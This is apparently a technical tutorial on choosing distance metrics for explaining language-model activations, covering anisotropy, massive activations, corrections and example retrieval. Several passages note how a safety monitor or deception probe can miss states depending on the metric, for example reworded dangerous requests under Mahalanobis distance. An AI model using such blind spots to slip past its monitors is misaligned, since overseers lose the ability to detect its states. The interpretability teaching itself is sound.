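# Choosing a Distance Metric for Explanations of Model Activations

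## What "nearby" means in an explanation of activations

An activation is the vector of numbers that a language model computes at one layer and one token position, where a token is a word or part of a word. The vector typically has thousands of unlabeled entries, so researchers tend to explain it by comparing it with something they understand better, such as the activations from a set of known lies or a vector rebuilt from a written description of the model's state. The explanation then depends on the claim that the two are close. A distance metric is a formula that takes two such vectors and returns a number for how far apart they are.

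"Close" commonly refers to one of four distances: Euclidean, cosine, Mahalanobis or downstream-effect. The choice of distance can change which of two activations is nearer to a third, and a safety monitor that flags a state under one distance may not flag it under another.

### How a transformer uses its activations

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as a series of additions. The model first turns each token into a vector. Attention blocks then move information between token positions, and MLP blocks transform the vector at a single position. The two kinds of block alternate, each reading the current vector and adding its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation taken after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the first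 20 layers added.

Nothing in this description gives individual coordinates any meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* starts from the finding that individual coordinates are nonetheless special in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales each coordinate's training updates separately. Some coordinates also reach extreme values, which strongly affects any formula that sums over coordinates.

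A normalisation layer rescales the stream before it enters each block. The older kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) breaks this into a projection onto the vectors whose coordinates sum to zero and a scaling to length √n, where n is the number of coordinates. RMSNorm drops the subtraction and keeps the scaling. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard. Both kinds remove the stream's original length before the block computes anything.

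An activation's length matters everywhere except after the last block, where the final normalisation comes straight before the output. Take the activations (10, 1) and (20, 2), which point the same way. RMSNorm maps both to the same vector, so the next block produces the same output for both, say (0, 5). The model adds that output to the unnormalised stream, which gives (10, 6) and (20, 7), and these vectors are about 12 degrees apart. They differ because the same update changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

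Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, write that last step as p = softmax(W N(y)). Here N normalises the final state y, the matrix W turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to make them probabilities. The usual way to compare two such distributions is the KL divergence:

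KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when the distributions p and q agree, and it grows as q assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under p. It is also asymmetric. If p splits evenly between two tokens and q assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(p ‖ q) is 0.51 with natural logarithms, while KL(q ‖ p) is 0.37.

### The tasks that need a distance

The oldest of these tasks is explanation by similar example, which shows the user the known cases closest to the one in question. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) survey the methods in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* and remark that "defining similarity is not trivial". They found that some methods apply Euclidean distance to a network's last hidden layer and others apply cosine distance to hidden representations, with no agreement on which is better. It also matters where distance is measured, because distances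 between hidden states depend on the model as well as the data, unlike distances between raw inputs. A good match can still mislead. If two objects are both red and round, a person may assume the model relied on colour when it relied on shape.

A second group of explanation methods rebuilds the activation. A sparse autoencoder expresses it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into text and then back into a vector. Researchers using either method have to decide whether the rebuilt vector is close enough to the original for the dictionary entries or the text to count as an explanation of the activation.

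Researchers also compare directions in activation space. A probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a property, such as truth or deception, from activations, and it defines one such direction. If a truth probe trained on geography questions points in nearly the same direction as one trained on arithmetic, that is some evidence that both detect the same property. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as "nearly the same direction".

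Distance can also help detect unusual activations after a researcher overwrites part of a network's state. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (the models that score answers during training), fits a mean and a covariance to activations from normal runs and flags an overwritten activation that falls too far from them. It then uses a second distance, in the reward model's score, to sort the flagged cases by consequence, labelling a case "pernicious" if the overwrite produced at least a tenth of the original difference in score.

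Finally, a distance can measure how much an intervention changes a model's output. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and observes the effect on the output. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) scores each patch by the KL divergence between the original and patched output distributions. Accuracy, a more obvious score, was unusable there because the model answered only 65 of 21,919 test prompts correctly.

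All of this applies to a pair of vectors, but a sentence yields one activation per token, and two sentences seldom have the same number of tokens. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that no established method exists for comparing the residual streams of prompts of different lengths. It tries eight combinations: cosine and Euclidean distance between token averages, plus two distances between whole sets of tokens, each with and without scaling every activation to unit length. Many studies average over tokens or keep only the last one, and that choice can change the result as much as the choice of distance formula.

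### The four formulas

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally and depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), which presents a tool for visualising how a network clusters its inputs, includes a short proof that rotating both vectors leaves the distance unchanged. Shifting both by the same amount also leaves it unchanged. The formula doesn't account for how much the data normally vary, so a gap of 2 in a coordinate counts the same whether that coordinate usually moves by 1 or by 1,000.

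Cosine distance depends on the angle alone:

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product and ‖x‖ is the length of x. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that for vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 1 + 1 − 2(x · y), which is exactly twice the cosine distance. The two formulas therefore rank neighbours identically on unit vectors, and any disagreement between their rankings on raw activations comes from differences in vector length.

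That disagreement can be large. Suppose an activation has length r, its target has length R, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. Mudarisov and colleagues write the squared Euclidean distance, in units of R², as (r/R)² + 1 − 2(r/R)c. If r/R equals 2c as c rises from 0 to one half, this distance stays at 1 even though the activation is turning towards its target. They observed such plateaus in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, where the direction of the residual stream kept approaching its final direction while the Euclidean distance hardly changed.

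Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance by default because embeddings carry meaning mainly in their direction, and because Euclidean distances bunch together in high dimensions while cosine stays stable. The second reason fails because cosine distance is, by Bouhsine's identity, Euclidean distance on rescaled vectors, and the angles between random directions in high dimensions also bunch together, close to 90 degrees. The first reason depends on how the model was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed that in certain recommender models, one can stretch the learned coordinates, changing every cosine, without changing any prediction. In response, Bouhsine proposes training on unit vectors from the start, and concedes that normalising afterwards does not fix the problem. A transformer's coordinates can be stretched less freely, since stretching one changes what the normalisation layer divides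 by, but its training does not directly reward meaningful angles between activations either.

Mahalanobis distance brings in the spread of the data. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from its mean, and the covariance of two coordinates measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. The distance is

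d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

The inverse matrix makes Mahalanobis distance equal to the Euclidean distance between whitened activations. Whitening multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), so the transformed data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Substituting the whitened vectors into the Euclidean formula gives the Mahalanobis formula above. When the original coordinates are uncorrelated, whitening just divides each one by its standard deviation.

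Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the scale of each coordinate. Doubling a coordinate throughout the data leaves the distance unchanged, because the coordinate's standard deviation doubles too. The Mahalanobis distance between two activations is also the largest difference in score that any linear probe can give them, measured in standard deviations of that probe's scores over the data.

The drawback of Mahalanobis distance is that Σ has to be estimated. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which offers both cosine and Mahalanobis distance for nearest-neighbour scoring, notes that Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to an ill-conditioned Σ, in which some variances are so close to zero that dividing by them amplifies noise. Its optional fix is to keep only the leading directions that together hold 95% of the variance, but any difference outside those directions then counts as zero.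 Thresholds also need to account for the number of coordinates, n. The squared distance from the mean averages n over the data, so an ordinary activation with 100 coordinates is at a distance of about 10. Taken literally, the default threshold of 2 in *reward-lens* would flag nearly every activation in a component of that size.

Downstream-effect distance skips the geometry of the activation and compares outputs:

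d(x, y) = KL(p(x) ‖ p(y))

Here p(x) is the distribution over next tokens when x stands at the chosen layer and position, with the rest of the prompt fixed. A difference between activations that doesn't affect the output is irrelevant, however large it is. The distance applies to only one prompt and one output, and computing it requires running the model. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, explains why arithmetic on the stream can't replace that run. Adding a vector v at one layer doesn't simply add v, or some simple function of v, to the later state, because the normalisation layers and MLP blocks in between respond nonlinearly. For very small changes, the pullback Fisher metric approximates the distance.

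### One anchor, four nearest neighbours

A model with two coordinates is enough to compare the four distances. The activation to explain, the anchor, is (10, 1). The first coordinate has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The output is the single number x₁ + 2x₂, with no normalisation layer before it, so the difference in output can stand in for the KL divergence. Four known activations are candidates for the nearest neighbour, and the smallest value in each column is in bold.

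| Candidate | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Downstream effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = (10, 3) | **2.00** | 0.0183 | 2.00 | 4 |
| c = (20, 2) | 10.05 | **0** | 1.41 | 12 |
| d = (15, 1) | 5.00 | 0.0005 | **0.50** | 5 |
| e = (16, −2) | 6.71 | 0.0250 | 3.06 | **0** |

Each candidate is nearest to the anchor under exactly one metric. Candidate b is nearest by Euclidean distance because it differs from the anchor by only 2, in one coordinate. But that coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so a gap of 2 is fairly large for this data, and b is third by Mahalanobis distance. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so the anchor becomes (1, 1) and d becomes (1.5, 1). They are then half a unit apart, although their raw distance is 5.

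Candidate c is twice the anchor, so the angle and the cosine distance between them are both zero. Yet c is the farthest of the four from the anchor by Euclidean distance, and it also changes the output the most, from 12 to 24. A normalisation layer just before the output would remove that effect.

Candidate e is the farthest from the anchor by both cosine and Mahalanobis distance, and some linear readout separates the two by three standard deviations. But replacing the anchor with e does not change the output, because 16 + 2(−2) and 10 + 2(1) both equal 12.

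A proper metric is zero only when two points are identical. The downstream measure here can be zero for two different points, but it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so it is a pseudometric. If KL divergence replaces the plain difference, the measure loses both of those properties. Cosine distance can also be zero for different points, and it violates the triangle inequality. For example, two 45-degree turns have a distance of 0.29 each, while a single 90-degree turn has a distance of 1.

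Cosine distance also depends on the location of the origin, because it measures angles from there. The table doesn't show this. If the mean of the data were (10, 0) and a researcher subtracted it first, as many do, the anchor would become (0, 1) and b would become (0, 3), making b the nearest by cosine distance. The other three columns would stay the same, provided the researcher added the mean back before running the model.

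### The same disagreement in real models

The toy numbers were chosen to make the four disagree, so they don't show whether the four also disagree on real activations. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) tested this on four small language models from different families. The test set had 1,200 sentences in five languages, expressing 40 meanings such as "hot" across ten subject areas. Some sentences were exact translations of each other, and others were free rewordings of the same meaning.

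Cosine distance gave the order most people would expect, with same-meaning pairs closest, then pairs from the same subject area, then unrelated pairs, but only after several dominant directions were removed. These directions mostly encoded properties such as the language of the sentence. Even then, with activations averaged over each sentence, the order held cleanly at only 19% to 76% of layers, depending on the model. Mahalanobis distance gave a less intuitive order at 84% to 100% of layers without removing any directions. Exact translations were nearest, and free rewordings of the same meaning were on average even farther apart than sentences about unrelated subjects. Each order almost never appeared under the other distance.

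This happens because whitening shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot, where sentences differ in subject, and stretches the directions with little variance, where they differ in wording. Godoy Ortiz had too few sentences to invert a full covariance matrix for 2,048 or more coordinates and kept 128 directions for the averaged activations. Godoy Ortiz also estimated the covariance from the test sentences themselves. With covariance estimated from other meanings or subject areas, exact translations stayed nearest in all 92 configurations tried, but the complete order held in only 41. The closeness of translations therefore looks solid, but the distance of rewordings less so. Still, anyone using Mahalanobis distance to find reworded versions of a dangerous request would have reason to worry about missing some.

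How well the distance between activations predicts the difference in a model's output depends on which activations are compared. Mudarisov and colleagues took the final states of 1,024 text passages in each of six models and correlated the cosine distance between pairs with the KL divergence between their predictions. The correlation ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 40% of the variation, and this is at the last layer, where distance should be most informative about the output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) found closer agreement, with rank correlations often above 0.7 in larger models, though weaker in intermediate layers. However, it compared each activation with an approximation of itself instead of with a state from another text. Its finding that larger approximation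 errors cause larger changes in the output supports using distance to score reconstructions, but gives little support to a claim that two different texts put the model in a similar state.

A statement that two activations are close can support a claim about what the data look like, what can be read out of the activations, or what the model does, so the first step is to identify which. Samples of normal activations can show whether a state is abnormal. Finding out whether a state carries information about deception takes labelled examples and a probe. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires changing the activation and observing the output. For example, candidate e is unusually far from the anchor for this data, and a probe can easily tell the two apart, but the model behaves the same with either.

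## Measuring how uneven the activations are

Euclidean and cosine distance work best when activations spread about equally in all directions around the origin. Activations in trained language models rarely do, and different kinds of unevenness distort different distances. Five measurements on a few thousand activations from the layer being studied show which problems are present. These measurements need no labels and little computing, so they are worth taking before choosing a distance.

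### Five measurements to run first

A good first measure is the mean cosine between randomly paired activations from unrelated texts. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used this average to measure anisotropy. It is 0 when the directions are evenly spread and approaches 1 when all activations point the same way. Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 words for each layer, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 random pairs.

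If every activation is scaled to length 1, the mean cosine equals the squared length of their average. It therefore measures how far the cloud of activations is from the origin. A cloud can be far from the origin and still be perfectly round, so we can't infer its shape from a high mean cosine.

Next, split the mean cosine by coordinate. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, average each term separately:

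contribution of coordinate i = average of xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The coordinates' contributions add up to the mean cosine. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an even split would give each about 0.02% of the total. If one coordinate contributes half of the total, the cosine mostly measures that coordinate.

PC1's share of the variance measures how much of the activations' spread around their mean lies along a single direction. It is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, computed after subtracting the mean, divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Some papers skip the subtraction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), for example, computes its anisotropy score from the raw activations, so a large shared mean raises the score even if the activations vary evenly around that mean. This difference alone can lead two papers to report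 quite different "anisotropy" for the same model.

The fourth measurement is the distribution of the norms, or lengths, of the activations. The median, the 99th percentile and the maximum are enough, preferably for each token position. A single very long activation can dominate anything that sums squares, including the covariance matrix and Euclidean reconstruction error.

The last step is to repeat these measurements without the first token of each text, because its activation can be long enough to dominate them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest squared singular value of the raw activations is at least M + αR, where M is the squared length of the first token's activation, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the others line up with the first. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first activation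 is 1,000 times as long as each of the rest. In units of an ordinary activation's squared length, M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total even if every other activation is at right angles to the first. That figure describes a single token, which can also inflate the scores of sparse autoencoders. The ratio in the example is realistic, since they observed first-token norms rising by factors of 1,000 to 10,000.

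Averaging over tokens doesn't help. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that token averages in Qwen2 and Phi-3 had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for nearly any two words, including random pairs, until the first position was excluded.

Dropping only the first position is sometimes not enough. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports extreme values in LLaMA2-7B at the first full stop or line break as well, and in Mixtral-8x7B also at words such as "and" and "of". It is safer to drop every token whose norm is far larger than the others.

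### Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and massive activations

Papers often treat these three as one phenomenon. Anisotropy is a property of the whole cloud. A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance is so large that it dominates similarity scores, and the related term "outlier feature" refers to a coordinate that is large at many tokens. A massive activation is a single number, the value of one coordinate at one token. ("Activation" here means one entry of the vector, unlike elsewhere in this field.)

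Ethayarajh compared ELMo, an older recurrent network, with the transformers BERT and GPT-2. All three were anisotropic in every layer above the input. In GPT-2, the mean cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. When this average is so high, a raw cosine means little on its own. For example, if random words have a mean cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than random words are on average.

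Timkey and van Schijndel then asked whether this similarity was spread across the coordinates. They drew 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia text and measured each coordinate's contribution. They also removed the largest contributors and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained. The table gives results for one late layer from each of their four transformers.

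| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained after removing 1 coordinate | After removing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

Each model's activations have 768 coordinates. In BERT and XLNet, removing one of them almost completely changes which tokens count as similar. In GPT-2, the largest coordinate contributes three quarters of the mean cosine, but removing it leaves most of the variation intact. A coordinate that is large and nearly constant raises all the cosines together without reordering them much, while one that is large and varies can reorder them. Mean contributions are therefore useful for screening, but the removal test is more reliable. Timkey and van Schijndel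 reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

They also set coordinates to zero one at a time in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the output. This mismatch was milder in BERT.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues found outlier features while compressing models to 8-bit numbers (*LLM.int8()*, 2022). They counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In models with around 6.7 billion parameters, such features appeared in every layer and affected 75% of positions, but the roughly 150,000 extreme values in a sequence fell in only six coordinates. Setting those coordinates to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text,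 by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random coordinates.

Dettmers and colleagues' finding doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-2 and XLNet result, because the interventions differ a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel removed single coordinates late in small models, where few layers remain to use them, while Dettmers and colleagues removed the whole set from much larger models. The 2021 paper therefore doesn't support the general conclusion that rogue dimensions don't matter to the model.

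Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguished massive activations from outlier features. Under their working definition, an activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short sentence's hidden state qualified, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. Using a version of the outlier-feature test, they found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a coordinate with massive activations.

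In older results for GPT-2, first tokens in layers 2 to 11 had a mean cosine above 0.99 with each other, while other tokens had a mean cosine of 0.623. Timkey and van Schijndel used inputs of 128 tokens, so fewer than 2% of random pairs contain a first token, which is too few to account for a mean cosine of 0.6. The first token can still easily dominate the variance. A model can therefore have both a high mean cosine and a variance dominated by the first token, and dropping the first token fixes only the variance.

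### How much models differ

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports maximum activation values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. It also found that very few principal components explain most of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but not in those of Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2.

Llama-3-8B does have massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found them at its start token in almost every layer, with norms at least a hundred times those of other tokens. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they were studying, which are never in the first position because Llama places a special start token before the text. Qwen models have no such token, so the first word of a sentence can receive the extreme values. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 8,000 and 40,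 and it shows how much the measurement depends on which tokens are sampled.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 models and kept every token. The largest activations ranged from the low hundreds in the Qwen3.5 family to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B-it. Model size does not reliably predict the peak. For example, gemma-2-9b peaked at 1,656, while the smaller gemma-2-2b peaked at 2,992. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. The peak also depends on the length of training. Ling-mini's rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

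Of the 24 models in their main comparison, 20 met the 2024 definition of a massive activation. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, despite a peak of 7,968, because the median value at that token was 13.9, which made the ratio only about 574. When choosing a distance, the size of the peak matters more than whether it meets the definition, because 7,968 squared is far larger than the sum of the squares of the ordinary values in either case.

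Anisotropy is more uniform across models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found mean cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found more than 0.85 at mid-depth in every model it tested. Input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, vary more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic of six models. A diagnostic run on the embeddings therefore can't replace one run on the layer of interest.

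### Where massive activations come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one or two early blocks that write extreme values into the residual stream. Because each later block only adds to the stream, these values persist until one or more late blocks cancel them by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the second layer's MLP block creates them and the second-to-last layer's MLP block removes them. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates.

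MLP blocks in these models multiply two linear readings of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate k, Sun, Canziani and colleagues approximate the output as

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a particular direction and λₖ is a large constant. Doubling the input along s quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

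Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, also arrive at quadratic growth but dispute what triggers it. The approximation assumes that the block's gating function passes its input through unchanged, which they found to be roughly true in only one of six models. They traced the trigger to a single input coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one random sequence while every other coordinate stayed below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest entry into position 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into position 0 or 1742 did not.

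The content of the text has little influence on the result. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-token activations of different inputs in Qwen3-4B and found that they kept almost the same direction once the spike had appeared. A cosine of 0.99 between the first-token activations of an honest and a deceptive answer is therefore no evidence that the model's state was similar in the two cases.

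Which coordinates spike depends on chance in training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds, and no two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates. A list of bad coordinates from one model is therefore useless for another trained separately. In the run they followed closely, the coordinates that ended up largest had reached the top ranks by about step 4,000 of 143,000. McClendon et al. also warn that the popular ratio of maximum to median can rise during training while the maximum falls, because the median falls faster.

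### Artefact or function

The trained model depends on these values being present but not on how they vary from text to text, much as a linear formula depends on its constant term. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37% and perplexity became infinite. Setting the activations to their average values instead changed almost nothing.

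Attention heads seem to use this constant. Each head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token has useful information. Normalisation turns a token with massive activations into almost the same vector every time, so heads can put their spare weight on that token and receive a nearly fixed update. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP output that creates the spike in Llama-3-8B, the sinks disappeared too.

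On the artefact view, a model with a different design would perform just as well without the spikes. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with explicit bias terms in attention, and these reached the same performance without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed the spikes by changing the normalisation, which kept the attention sinks and did not hurt language modelling.

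In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) defends the functional view of spikes by testing one alternative, that they are an artefact of using a single stream as both scratchpad and answer. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate stream for the answer, and an outlier still formed in that stream at the start token. In the larger model, this outlier was smaller than the one in an ordinary transformer but about three times as concentrated on the first token. A penalty meant to keep the answer stream sparse made the outlier even more concentrated.

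This experiment counts against the scratchpad hypothesis, but one of Vemula's own comparison models counts against the claim that outliers are needed. That model normalised the vectors that attention compares, a change known to shrink outliers. The start-token concentration fell from 1.01 to 0.13, and perplexity stayed in the same narrow range. Both sides can be right, because a transformer can be designed to work without massive activations even though a model that already has them breaks when they are removed. People who explain activations nearly always work with a finished model, so its dependence on massive activations is what matters to them.

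### Does attention cause anisotropy, or do a few coordinates?

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) presents evidence against the usual explanation of anisotropy, that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction, as the whole cause. If it were, models that read characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic, but they were not, and some were more so. Speech transformers had mean cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were anisotropic in at least one layer, while most convolutional networks, which have no attention, were not.

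One proposed explanation is that attention itself makes the activations uneven. Adding a common vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block made its attention sharper (more focused on a few tokens). In BERT models, the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that attention compares, drifted along shared directions during training as attention sharpened. Training may therefore lead to a common drift because the drift allows sharp attention.

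Timkey and van Schijndel call anisotropy an artefact of a few coordinates. Their claim is about where the shared component lies, so it is compatible with the other claim, which is about why training produces that component. Both would be true if training caused a drift concentrated in three coordinates.

The word "inherent" is harder to defend. Attention does not guarantee anisotropy, since two of the vision transformers, MiT and ViT, showed little of it. Attention is not necessary either, because ELMo was anisotropic without it. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999, but averages of the same model's token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453, so the choice of vector mattered more than the architecture.

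Token frequency probably also contributes to anisotropy. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less during later training in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. They also cite work suggesting that a perfectly even spread can conflict with clustered data. Anisotropy therefore needs correcting only where it hides the differences a comparison is meant to measure.

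### Corrections and what they discard

A small example shows how the main corrections differ. The activations have four uncorrelated coordinates. The first is rogue, with mean 20 and standard deviation 10 over the data, while the others each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The activations u = (30, 2, 1, −2) and v = (30, −2, −1, 2) have the same rogue coordinate but opposite values in the other three. The activation w = (10, 2, 1, −2) differs from u only in the rogue coordinate.

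The dot product of u and v is 900 − 4 − 1 − 4 = 891, and both have squared length 909, so their cosine is 891/909 = 0.980. The rogue coordinate contributes 0.990 and the other three together contribute −0.010. Without the rogue coordinate, the cosine is −1.

| Treatment | Similarity of u and v | Similarity of u and w |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Cosine after centring | 0.835 | −0.835 |
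| Cosine after standardising | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rank correlation | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cosine without the rogue coordinate | −1 | 1 |

The raw cosines for v and w are nearly equal. Subtracting the random-pair baseline, as Ethayarajh did, would lower both by the same amount, which makes scores comparable between layers or models but cannot change which neighbour is nearest.

Centring subtracts the mean activation, which removes only the position of the cloud. It works well when the rogue coordinate is large but steady. Here the coordinate also varies a lot, so after centring, v looks far more similar to u than w does. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance.

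Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most reliable correction tested, helping everywhere except in BERT's early layers. It discards the coordinates' relative scale, so a coordinate that is mostly noise counts as much as any other. Unlike full whitening, it does not remove correlations between coordinates.

Massive activations can spoil standardising. Suppose a coordinate equals 2,500 at one token in a thousand and stays near zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation is then about 79, and dividing by 79 shrinks the ordinary differences between the other 999 tokens in that coordinate to almost nothing. The mean and standard deviation should come from a sample that excludes the extreme tokens.

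Removing top components means centring the activations and then deleting the few directions with the most variance. In the example, PC1 is the rogue coordinate, so removing it gives the last row of the table. This method also discards any useful information along the deleted directions. Godoy Ortiz removed directions that encode language, which is fine for comparing meanings but would badly impair a monitor that has to notice a switch of language. The number of components to remove is also a judgement call. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 in poor agreement with human judgements. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number helped GPT-2 much.

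Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank within the activation. It needs no statistics from other data and caps the influence of any outlier, but it discards all magnitudes. A rogue coordinate still tends to take the top or bottom rank, so u and v keep a positive score. In the 2021 tests, rank correlation improved results at every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. Ranking and standardising both work one coordinate at a time, so they can miss an outlier direction that is spread over many coordinates.

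These corrections are only for measurement, so a researcher who patches an activation back into the model has to undo them first. The experiment on LLaMA2-7B shows that a massive activation carries so little information about the text that it can be left out of a comparison, but that patching in a vector with a zero in its place would wreck the model's output. The researcher might then blame the damage on the concept under study. Outlier features need even more care because they vary across many tokens. A researcher should check how replacing them with their average affects the output before assuming it is safe.

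## Retrieving similar examples with Euclidean or cosine distance

Explaining an activation by similar examples requires a store of activations from known texts and a rule for deciding which are nearest to the new one. Suppose a model has given a deceptive answer and an investigator searches its training data for the nearest examples. The search might return other deceptive answers or unrelated texts with the same layout. Which ones rank first can depend on the search settings as well as on the answer.

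### The procedure

The investigator has five choices to make, and has to apply them identically to the stored texts and the new one.

1. Pick a layer. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, which tests nearest-neighbour prediction on BERT and RoBERTa models, often got its best results from layers before the last.
2. Reduce each text to one vector. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, test both common options, which are to take the activation at the last token or to average over all tokens.
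3. Subtract the mean of the stored activations, after dropping tokens with extreme norms.
4. Choose a distance and rank the stored texts by it.
5. Choose how many neighbours to show. With only one, a single odd or mislabelled example becomes the whole explanation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, the best number ranged from 1 to 60.

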